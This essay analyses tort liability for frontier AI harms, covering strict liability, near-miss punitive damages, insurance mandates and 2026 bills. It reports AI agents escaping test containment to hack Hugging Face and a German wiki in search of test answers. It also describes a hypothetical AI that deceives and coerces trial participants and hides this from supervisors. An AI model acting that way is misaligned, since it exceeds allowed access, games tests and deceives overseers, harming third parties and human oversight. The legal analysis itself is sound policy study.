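# Tort law and liability for AI risks imposed without consent

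## Strict liability for risks imposed without consent

Tort law lets a person sue for a civil wrong other than breach of contract, and the usual remedy is money. In the United States, most of it is state law that judges have developed case by case. Lawyers and economists have proposed using it to govern artificial intelligence, chiefly by making the few companies that train the most capable models (frontier developers) pay for the harm those models cause. The idea gained support in Congress in autumn 2026, after AI firms disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and outside companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

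Much of this rests on a moral complaint that developers keep the revenue from a risky system while exposing people who never bought it, and may never have heard of it, to part of the risk without asking or compensating them. Imposing a risk means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. This is common in ordinary life. Every driver endangers other people without asking, but most of those people drive too, so the risks are mutual and roughly even out. Almost nobody imposes a comparable risk on a frontier AI developer. Developers could fairly reply that strangers also stand to gain from AI without paying for it, though the people who gain may not be the people who are harmed.

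Economists call this problem a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost bear it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats negative externalities as the core policy problem of frontier AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor now at the University of Houston, considers two remedies, a tax and liability. For carbon dioxide he prefers the tax, because economists can estimate the damage from one more ton, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He expects the reverse with AI, where no one can say how much risk a given training run adds, but harm will more often be traceable to an identifiable system and the firms behind it.

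### What tort law pays for

Most US tort liability is based on negligence, meaning the defendant pays if their failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if they took reasonable care. In both cases, courts ordinarily award compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the plaintiff's losses. They sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter.

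Neither negligence nor strict liability normally compensates people for exposure to risk alone. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court considered a pipefitter who had worked in asbestos dust for about three years and had not fallen ill. Applying the federal statute on railway workers, it refused him damages for his fear of cancer and a lump sum for future medical checks. Some states are more willing to award the cost of checks, but if a thousand people run a 1 percent risk and ten are harmed, generally only those ten have a claim. So even a perfect system of strict liability would not pay people for bearing risk. It would still give each of them something of value, a right to full compensation if the risk harms them, which negligence gives only to the victims of careless defendants.

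Negligence governs how carefully people carry on an activity, while strict liability also governs whether they carry it on and how much, as the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980. Suppose a system would earn its developer $120 million but has a 2 percent chance of doing $10 billion of harm to strangers. A $60 million precaution would cut that chance to 1 percent, reducing expected harm by $100 million, so a court would call it reasonable. Under negligence, the developer buys the precaution, expects to clear $60 million, and owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. The remaining risk is still an expected loss of $100 million to strangers, so the project does $40 million more harm than good. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay that $100 million as well, and so would drop the project.

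The example assumes that the developer can pay $10 billion. A defendant who cannot pay what a court would award is judgment-proof, and Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the developer has only $4 billion in assets, the precaution still costs $60 million, but under strict liability it now reduces the firm's expected damages by only $40 million (1 percent of $4 billion). The firm therefore skips the precaution and goes ahead, expecting to pay $80 million in damages against $120 million in revenue. Under negligence, the same firm would buy the precaution, because spending $60 million would eliminate the whole $80 million in expected damages. When the possible harm far exceeds the defendant's wealth, strict liability can thus produce less care than negligence, and it no longer stops the bad project.

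This matters for AI because much of the concern is about very large harms. It also matters for smaller harms when the only available defendant is the person who misused the model. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that victims will go unpaid if they can sue only small, hostile actors with little money. For harms too large for any developer to pay for, Weil separately proposes punitive damages in cases that nearly became catastrophes. For other harms, he proposes strict liability for ordinary compensatory damages.

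### Why negligence may miss AI harms

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. Avoiding the activity altogether does not count as a precaution. A court will consider whether a driver should have braked sooner, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. This works tolerably for most activities because people know what being careful involves, but with frontier AI they often don't. Weil observes that no one yet knows how to build highly reliable AI systems that stay safe at any level of capability, and that a standard of reasonable care would require only well-established safety practices. If a developer ran every standard test and the model still deceived its operators in some new way and hurt someone, the plaintiff may be unable to name any omitted precaution other than not training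 the model.

Carelessness can also be hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, rests partly on the argument that victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the records of design, training and safety decisions. The group overstates the problem, since plaintiffs can force disclosure once a suit is under way, but an injured bystander would still need experts to read the records. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, also found few precedents on how careful AI developers have to be.

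Negligence law still works in some cases. If a company tests a capable hacking model with weak containment and the model escapes, any competent lawyer can name the missing precaution. But negligence doesn't cover harm that occurs even though the developer took the precautions the field knew how to take.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts have long applied strict liability to activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case decided by the House of Lords in 1868. Rylands, a mill owner, had contractors build a reservoir on his land. Water broke through old mine shafts under it and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had to pay even though he himself had not been careless. The judges held that someone who brings onto land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does, at least where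 the use of the land is not natural.

American courts took up the idea unevenly. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law known as Restatements, which courts often follow though they need not. Section 520 of its Second Restatement of Torts (1977) lists six factors for a court to weigh:

- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk of some harm to people or property;
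- whether the resulting harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The sixth factor gave useful industries an obvious defense. The Third Restatement dropped both that factor and the weighing of factors. Under its section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not one of common usage. Blasting is the standard example. A neighbor's pet tiger falls under a related rule about wild animals. Weil uses both examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, written for a general audience, and argues that frontier AI development resembles them.

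Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) that AI will pose some risk to digital infrastructure no matter what precautions anyone takes. He draws on the developers' own account of their products, in which models are quickly getting better at breaking into computer systems, partly because companies train them for it, and the guardrails are bound to be imperfect. The risk also looks easy to prove foreseeable. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, relays an Axios report that leading AI executives and researchers think a major incident is inevitable.

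Showing "some risk" does not establish a highly significant one, however, and actual accidents tend to look like carelessness. In a 1990 case, *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, a tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because ordinary care with the car would have prevented the leak, and negligence law could deal with a lack of such care. AI developers would cite this case. Porcaro's leading example is an OpenAI test that ended in breaches at outside companies. He describes the model as having few safeguards, which supports a negligence claim more than a strict liability claim. The best test case for strict liability would be one in which a developer took every proper precaution and still lost control of its model.

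Misuse raises a different problem, because section 20 is about the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and a terrorist using a chatbot does not take reasonable care. Older explosives cases offer plaintiffs some help. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store and blew it up to hide their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court still held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable. It is unclear whether a court would extend that ruling to a model that thousands of companies use legitimately.

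Whether an activity is in "common usage" depends on how it is described. Many people use AI, but a plaintiff would say that the relevant activity is training and releasing frontier models, which very few firms do, and that this is as uncommon as blasting. However, the commentary to section 20 classes electric wires and gas mains as common usage because nearly everyone is connected to them, even though a single company may run them. A popular chatbot seems similar. The comparison is weaker for models that a developer is still training or testing internally, because the public is not connected to them and does not yet benefit from them. The requirement that the activity not be in common usage may therefore be easiest to meet before a product goes on sale, which is also when some of the 2026 incidents happened.

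The Restatement's rule covers physical harm, meaning bodily injury and damage to land or tangible property. Porcaro concedes that stolen data and financial loss have traditionally fallen outside the doctrine, and says his case is no "slam-dunk". He thinks courts could stretch the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects, as when a hospital's systems fail. It would apply more naturally to the disasters people fear, such as an engineered pathogen or a wrecked power grid, than to the hacking that AI agents have actually done.

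Weil also believes the doctrine fits, but he does not expect courts to apply it by default. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the law review article behind his proposals, he names the need to prove negligence as one of two shortcomings of current US law. He would rather have legislatures act early, because developers respond to the liability they expect and judges might take longer to settle the rule than the technology allows. Porcaro looks to state legislatures for a similar reason, since tort is state law and they can change it without Congress. Weil's reading of present doctrine seems right. A court could adopt strict liability for frontier AI without breaking any rule, but it would have to make favorable choices on all three of these points, and nothing compels it to.

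### Objections

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability might hinder innovation. Answering their essay in 2024, Weil first argues that a developer who must pay for harm will give up only those projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. This is true if the developer collects the benefits. The $120 million system discussed earlier costs $60 million to make safer and then leaves $100 million of expected harm. If it would also bring $90 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them, the world would be $50 million better off with it, but the developer would face a $40 million loss and wouldn't build it.

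Weil recognizes this and has a second reply, which is to subsidize the benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes, as Congress already does with billions of dollars. Exempting developers from liability for the harm they cause is also a subsidy, but a poorly targeted one, because it benefits the riskiest projects most. This argument is convincing in principle, but in practice it depends on the subsidies reaching the projects that liability would otherwise stop, and nobody has shown that they do.

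He also argues that strict liability compares well with negligence and regulation. Courts would find it easier to apply than negligence because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field, though they would still have to decide what caused the harm. Only strict liability gives developers a reason to keep looking for new safety practices, because it makes them pay for every injury. Under negligence, a firm can stop once it meets the accepted standard, and regulators can require known practices but are poorly placed to make companies look for new ones.

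Open-source development is a harder case. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot monitor what people do with the model or take it back, and usually earns little from it directly. Kahn lists damage to open-source AI among the drawbacks of strict liability, along with the possibility that AI companies would move into their customers' businesses, presumably because a firm that must pay for harm others cause with its model may prefer to use it itself. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a developer would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the weights it had released. Few volunteers or small firms could bear that liability, though the bill covers only very large models.

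Weil would not exempt developers of open models from liability. If Meta publishes a model and terrorists build a bioweapon with a modified copy, he thinks Meta could plausibly be liable. He worries that liability reaches too little. Suppose a Chinese lab learns from Meta's release, the competition makes OpenAI hurry, and a carelessly built OpenAI system hurts someone. No court would trace that injury back to Meta, so Weil suggests that open release may need direct regulation as well. Anyone who thinks open models do a lot of good that their developers aren't paid for will find this unsatisfying, and the answer to that objection depends mostly on the subsidy argument.

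Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, raises a more technical objection using a model whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). In the model, AI providers sell the same service to productive users, attackers and the targets who defend themselves against those attackers. Liability raises the price for all three. When a target defends itself, the higher price makes both sides spend less on attack and defense without changing how often attacks succeed, which saves resources. But the higher price also drives away some productive users, and a target who expects compensation defends itself less, which makes attacking more profitable. The best level of liability balances these effects and can be well short of full. With a single provider and no change in who can get cybersecurity services, full liability is never best if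 the service is worth providing at all. Even when the provider can add guardrails that leave productive uses intact, the best level can be zero under some conditions if there are enough productive users. A rule requiring every provider to use such guardrails would make liability redundant.

This qualifies the claim that developers should always pay in full, but only to a limited extent, because Gans models attacks on targets that can protect themselves. The analysis doesn't cover bystanders in an epidemic, who have no defenses to neglect, or a model that goes wrong without an attacker. Tort law also already partly addresses careless victims, since under the Third Restatement a plaintiff who failed to take reasonable precautions recovers less, even in a strict liability case.

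### Bills and drafts

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Taken literally, that is strict liability, but Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, were defending existing law, which mostly means negligence. Eastland quotes a researcher who calls it "unsettled" whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts alone. Weil warned in a Bloomberg interview that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. The Fulcrum describes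 a federal policy framework that, contrary to Bessent's remark, would spare developers responsibility when a third party misuses their tools.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. The bill would amend the hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to create criminal and civil liability, according to the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. These conditions make the liability fault-based rather than strict. A plaintiff would not have to prove intent to hack, but one suing a developer would still have to show what reasonable safeguards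 were.

The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Trahan released it on October 7, 2026 as a discussion draft, the stage before a formal bill, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. A week earlier, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, had urged strict liability for developers at Hawley's Senate hearing, though he also praised the common law's ability to adapt without Congress.

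An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, combines negligence and strict liability. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for liability in the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous. The fourth is called strict liability, but in design cases US courts commonly ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer design, which again requires the plaintiff to name a precaution.

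The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026 for legislators to adopt, would impose strict liability without that qualification, but only above a threshold. It applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and only after such a model has caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Courts normally classify an activity by the risk it carries beforehand. Classifying it by the resulting harm avoids the arguments about common usage and leftover risk, but would leave a company that loses $50 million to a rogue agent with ordinary tort law. The threshold also concentrates strict liability on the largest losses, where developers are most likely to be unable to pay the damages.

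The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove, by letting courts order disclosure of evidence and presume a causal link. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 remains, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally, so European consumers will have a claim for some losses that the American doctrine leaves out. Claimants must still show a defect, although courts can presume one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. In a July 2025 study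 for the European Parliament, the jurist Andrea Bertolini argued that the withdrawn directive had been the wrong instrument and that the EU should adopt strict liability for high-risk AI systems.

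## Punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen

Even under strict liability, plaintiffs can collect no more than a developer and its insurers can pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way around that limit. He starts from the view that most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in events for which nobody could pay compensation. Extinction is the extreme case, since no one would be left to sue. A lesser disaster might leave no working courts, or might cost more than the people responsible have. Weil calls such harms practically non-compensable and their risks uninsurable.

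In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest liability policies at about $10 billion. US regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million when pricing small changes in the risk of death, so at that value such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. A developer with no other money would be judgment-proof against any larger damages.

No court could collect damages after the catastrophe, so Weil would have courts award them after near misses, when a developer causes harm that it can pay for but that could easily have been a catastrophe. The victims would receive compensation for their own injuries, plus punitive damages based on the catastrophe the developer risked. Weil also suggests a law that would put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

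Part of this idea comes from *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), in which Shavell and a fellow economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability. Suppose each of a company's spills does $1 million of harm, but victims trace only one spill in four. The company can then expect to pay an average of $250,000 per spill. If courts charge it $4 million for each traced spill, $3 million of it punitive, the average rises to $1 million. Weil extends this correction to harm that nobody could collect damages for and that, in a near miss, never happened.

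The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed punitive damages for AI in a 2023 blog post, *Foom Liability* ("foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively). Hanson would multiply damages by a fixed factor for each danger sign present from a checklist that includes self-improvement. With a factor of 4, three signs would multiply the damages by 64. He wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told AXRP that Hanson's formula is arbitrary. It weights every sign equally, and many of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still have plenty of discretion and the damages would only loosely track the harm the developer had risked.

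### The formula

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives his own formula for the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the total expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes (the chance of each one times its cost), as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system.
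- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total practically compensable harm from the developer's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the practically compensable harms.

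N sets the total bill, and the two fractions divide it among the plaintiffs.

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The system was plainly not doing what its operators wanted. Its goals may have been too narrow to lead to anything worse, but the people who deployed it could not have been confident of that. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. N is then $2 billion. Each plaintiff suffered one hundredth of the compensable harm, and EP equals EA because all the injuries are alike, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

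If the relative elasticity (EP/EA) were one half and nothing else changed, each award would halve to $10 million. But EA is an average, so if one kind of harm falls below it, another must lie above it. The victims of that other harm collect the difference, and the total stays at N. If all the compensable harms from a system have the same weak connection to the catastrophic risk, each has a relative elasticity of 1 and the developer still owes the full $2 billion.

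### When the near miss is unlikely

The example treats the near miss as certain. Suppose instead that the bad trial had only a 10 percent chance of happening, and that the system could have done no other compensable harm. The award then depends on what CT means. If CT is the harm actually done, $10 million, the plaintiffs still collect $2 billion between them. But the developer has only a 10 percent chance of having to pay that, so it expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. If CT is the harm expected beforehand, $1 million, the award rises to $20 billion and the developer expects to pay $2 billion, which equals the risk.

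| Chance of the near miss | Total award if CT is harm done | Expected payment | Total award if CT is expected harm | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.1% | $2 billion | $2 million | $2 trillion | $2 billion, if anyone could pay it |

Weil's explanation supports both readings. He defines CT as expected harm, but describes estimating it as measuring "how much legally compensable harm the system has actually done." His stated aim, that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause others, requires the expected-harm reading. So does his claim that reducing compensable harm without reducing N would not lower a developer's expected punitive damages. That reading also matches Polinsky and Shavell, who in effect divide the harm by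 the chance that the injurer will have to pay for it.

The award grows as the near miss becomes less likely, until the developer is judgment-proof again. A company with $50 billion could pay in full for a risk with $2 billion in expected harm only if the near miss had at least a 4 percent chance of happening. The proposal therefore works best for systems that would probably fail in some small way before causing a catastrophe.

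### Obstacles in US law

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which roughly means consciously disregarding a known and serious risk. A developer that was merely careless, or that was strictly liable without being careless, would owe none. Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove recklessness in AI cases.

Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of the critics Weil answered in 2024, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had been unable to reduce the risk. A plaintiff might then meet the requirement for punitive damages more easily, but that wouldn't settle how much the developer owes for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

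The Constitution also limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, against an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against its customer. The Court said that few awards would satisfy due process if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was much above single digits. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the developer would pay each plaintiff $900,000 in punitive damages, or $90 million in total, for a $2 billion risk.

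*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be harder to overcome. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the suit, although it may consider the risk to others when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. In a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, nearly all the victims would be people outside the suit.

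Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on unrealized risks, but *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) comes close. TXO, an oil and gas company, made a baseless challenge to Alliance's title to some drilling rights. Alliance spent $19,000 on lawyers, and a jury awarded it $10 million in punitive damages, more than 500 times as much. The Supreme Court let the award stand. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the lead opinion, took into account the millions that the scheme could have cost Alliance if it had worked. He borrowed a state court's example of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, which is a near miss in Weil's sense.

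In *Philip Morris*, however, the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. The $2 billion of expected harm in the clinical-trial case comes to about $6 a person if it is spread evenly over the US population. Counting only the plaintiff's share would therefore barely raise the award.

### Courts and legislatures

Weil believes state courts have the power to drop the malice requirement, but he doesn't expect them to use it. Courts never took up Polinsky and Shavell's theory, and he points out that both scholars are much more prestigious than he is. He also sees no way for judges to relax the requirements for punitive damages in AI cases alone, whereas they could declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous without affecting other industries.

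A legislature can write a rule that covers only AI and announce it before the first case. Weil would also have legislatures change wrongful-death law. Almost no state counts the value of a life to the person who lost it, so a jury following current law would set N too low.

He adds that a statute might ease the constitutional problem, because due process is partly about fair notice of the penalty. This is plausible for the ratio limit but less convincing for *Philip Morris*, which rested partly on the difficulty of defending against the claims of absent strangers. A legislature could perhaps avoid that difficulty by making the sum a civil penalty payable to the state, but it would then be a fine rather than tort damages.

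Legislatures may not act. Weil told AXRP that they almost never pass laws making it easier to sue, and that many of the state legislators he had talked to were afraid of opposing the tech lobby. He hopes liability will look moderate once people are seriously discussing bans and moratoria.

He has since helped draft bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make a developer strictly liable when its system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, provided no user or intermediary intended the act or could reasonably have anticipated it. As the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* described them in July 2025, the bills do not include damages for near misses.

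### Practical objections

Juries would have to estimate N, and experts disagree widely about it. If the clinical-trial jury settled on a 0.002 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 0.2 percent, each plaintiff's punitive damages would fall from $20 million to $200,000. Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and, for each one, estimate the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum for N, since evaluators won't think of everything.

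His main reply is that every policy on AI risk rests on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it. A jury would make its estimate later than a regulator and with better evidence, because a particular system would already have failed in a particular way. This advantage is limited because N is supposed to reflect only what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. The failure might help show what a careful developer would have noticed, but the jury is not allowed to raise N just because the failure happened.

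Weil also argues that juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they don't consistently err too high or too low. That is true only if the developer can pay whatever they award. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, but half of all juries award nothing and the other half award $4 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $3 billion would expect to pay only $1.5 billion.

Developers might also remove the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. The operator of the clinical-trial system could train it never to deceive patients without changing whatever would make it dangerous in a more powerful position. Weil acknowledges this in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and says the formula should therefore weight elasticity heavily. However, the elasticity terms only divide the damages among plaintiffs, so weighting them more heavily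 would not change what the developer owes. Multiplying by EP alone would reduce awards for loosely related harms, but the developer would then usually pay less than N. The expected-harm reading of CT protects better against this problem because it makes each near miss more expensive as near misses become rarer, at least until the developer can't pay.

A catastrophe might also come without any near miss. Weil concedes that his proposal fails if developers can be confident of this, though he sees no strong reason to think it likely. In principle, the proposal can work even if no near miss ever happens, as long as developers believe that one would probably come before a catastrophe. Weil suggests that one might, because a system with narrow goals may have no reason to avoid discovery, and a more ambitious one may try to seize control too early and fail. Neither reason applies to a system that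 behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control. Weil would back up liability with compulsory insurance, partly for developers who expect few near misses.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They were looking for answers to the test problems, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a "warning shot" and attributes it mainly to a research model for internal use only.

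AI agents outside their developers' control now cause harms small enough for developers to pay for. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, identifies the incident as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions. The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it. OpenAI found out about a week later. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that thousands of OpenAI agents took over a German programming site and posted more than 18,000 messages.

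Commentators disagree about what these incidents reveal about larger risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches the Hugging Face breach to a list of warning signs for loss of control, including the unauthorized acquisition of resources. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, treats the breach as a lapse in oversight and criticizes inflated claims about such events.

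A plaintiff arguing for a large N would stress that the agents pooled their discoveries, that some continued after noting that the attack might be unauthorized, and that a model with worse aims would have gone undetected for just as many days. OpenAI could answer that it had reduced the safeguards for the test, that the agents were only trying to get test answers, and that their target stopped them.

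The elasticity would be just as hard to settle. OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. Dropping those tasks, or giving the models an acceptable way to give up, might have cheaply prevented much of this breach, but it would have done little about what a model might do for other reasons. Better isolation and monitoring, which OpenAI says it is now adding, would reduce both risks. Weil's test is based on the most cost-effective precaution against the smaller harm. In this case, that may have been dropping the tasks or letting the models give up, which would imply a low elasticity even though the incident looks like a serious warning.

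The breach has already disrupted OpenAI's work, even without a court judgment. The company quarantined the main model's weights, and OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it stopped developing and testing its advanced models for two weeks.

A plaintiff trying to prove recklessness would point out that an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and that the cybersecurity tests resumed in July after a first round of security fixes. OpenAI says the leaders handling that response did not then know what the activity meant. These facts are public because OpenAI published them. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since their records can help a plaintiff prove causation and knowledge. Near-miss damages would make this worse, because a candid report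 on a small breach could become the main evidence in a claim for billions. Weil's definition of N covers what a developer should have known, so in theory a company gains nothing by not looking, but a court would struggle to establish what an investigation would have found if nobody carried it out.

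## Compulsory insurance, liability caps and public backstops

Courts can award near-miss damages only after something has gone wrong, whereas compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for the risk beforehand. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of liability cover its developer must carry. The developer could then deploy the system only if an insurer examined it and offered a policy the developer could afford. Weil told AXRP that he trusts this more than a licensing regime, in which the government decides whether to approve each model.

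In the earlier example, strict liability didn't stop a developer with $4 billion in assets from running a 2 percent risk of $10 billion in harm to earn $120 million. If the law requires $10 billion of insurance, an insurer must charge $200 million to break even, or $100 million if the developer first spends $60 million on the precaution that halves the risk. The project loses money either way, so the developer drops it.

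Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If the same system earned $300 million, the developer would not buy the precaution unless the insurer noticed it and cut the premium.

Few developers would buy this much cover voluntarily. A firm that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little reason to insure against damages it would never pay, as Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). A mandate would also mean that an insurer with its own money at stake had to judge the risk independently of the developer. Weil's example on AXRP was Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, didn't believe in existential risk. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that a mandate achieves little unless developers are liable, because premiums track only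 the damages a client might owe.

In the Berkman Klein Center's Harvard talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil presented a framework that would require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. Each policy would cover the whole developer for a year, but a new frontier training run, a release of model weights or an unexpected capability would reopen the terms. Because insurers have no history of AI catastrophes, they would base premiums on what they can observe, such as training compute, test results and the scale of deployment. They would charge more where the evidence was unclear, which would give developers an incentive to make their systems easier to inspect.

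The amount of insurance a regulator could require is uncertain. Weil's 2024 paper treats harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable, although he puts the largest existing policies at $10 billion. He would start near $10 billion and let developers prove that they can buy more. If a developer obtained $100 billion of insurance, compensatory damages would deal with harms up to that amount, and near-miss damages would reflect only the risk of larger harms.

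Insurers can go bankrupt too. An insurer with $10 billion of capital loses all of it whether a catastrophe costs $20 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no reason to charge more for the larger one. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he expects tighter containment and monitoring to reduce both large and small risks. That seems right for those precautions, but an insurer might equally accept a cheap fix that prevents only the small claims.

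### A cap borrowed from nuclear power

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a different design, in which frontier developers would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Victims could sue only the developer, not its customers or suppliers. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance. Cristian Trout was an independent researcher when he wrote the paper and now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents.

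The cap is meant to make the risk insurable. Trout expects that premiums for such large and uncertain risks would otherwise be prohibitive. Limiting victims to suing one firm also helps, because insurers don't have to set money aside for several clients over the same disaster. Trout also doubts that liability far above a figure such as $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would cut back their activity instead. But cutting back is the right response when a project's remaining risk exceeds its benefits, so this argument depends on his further claim that frontier AI benefits people who don't pay for it.

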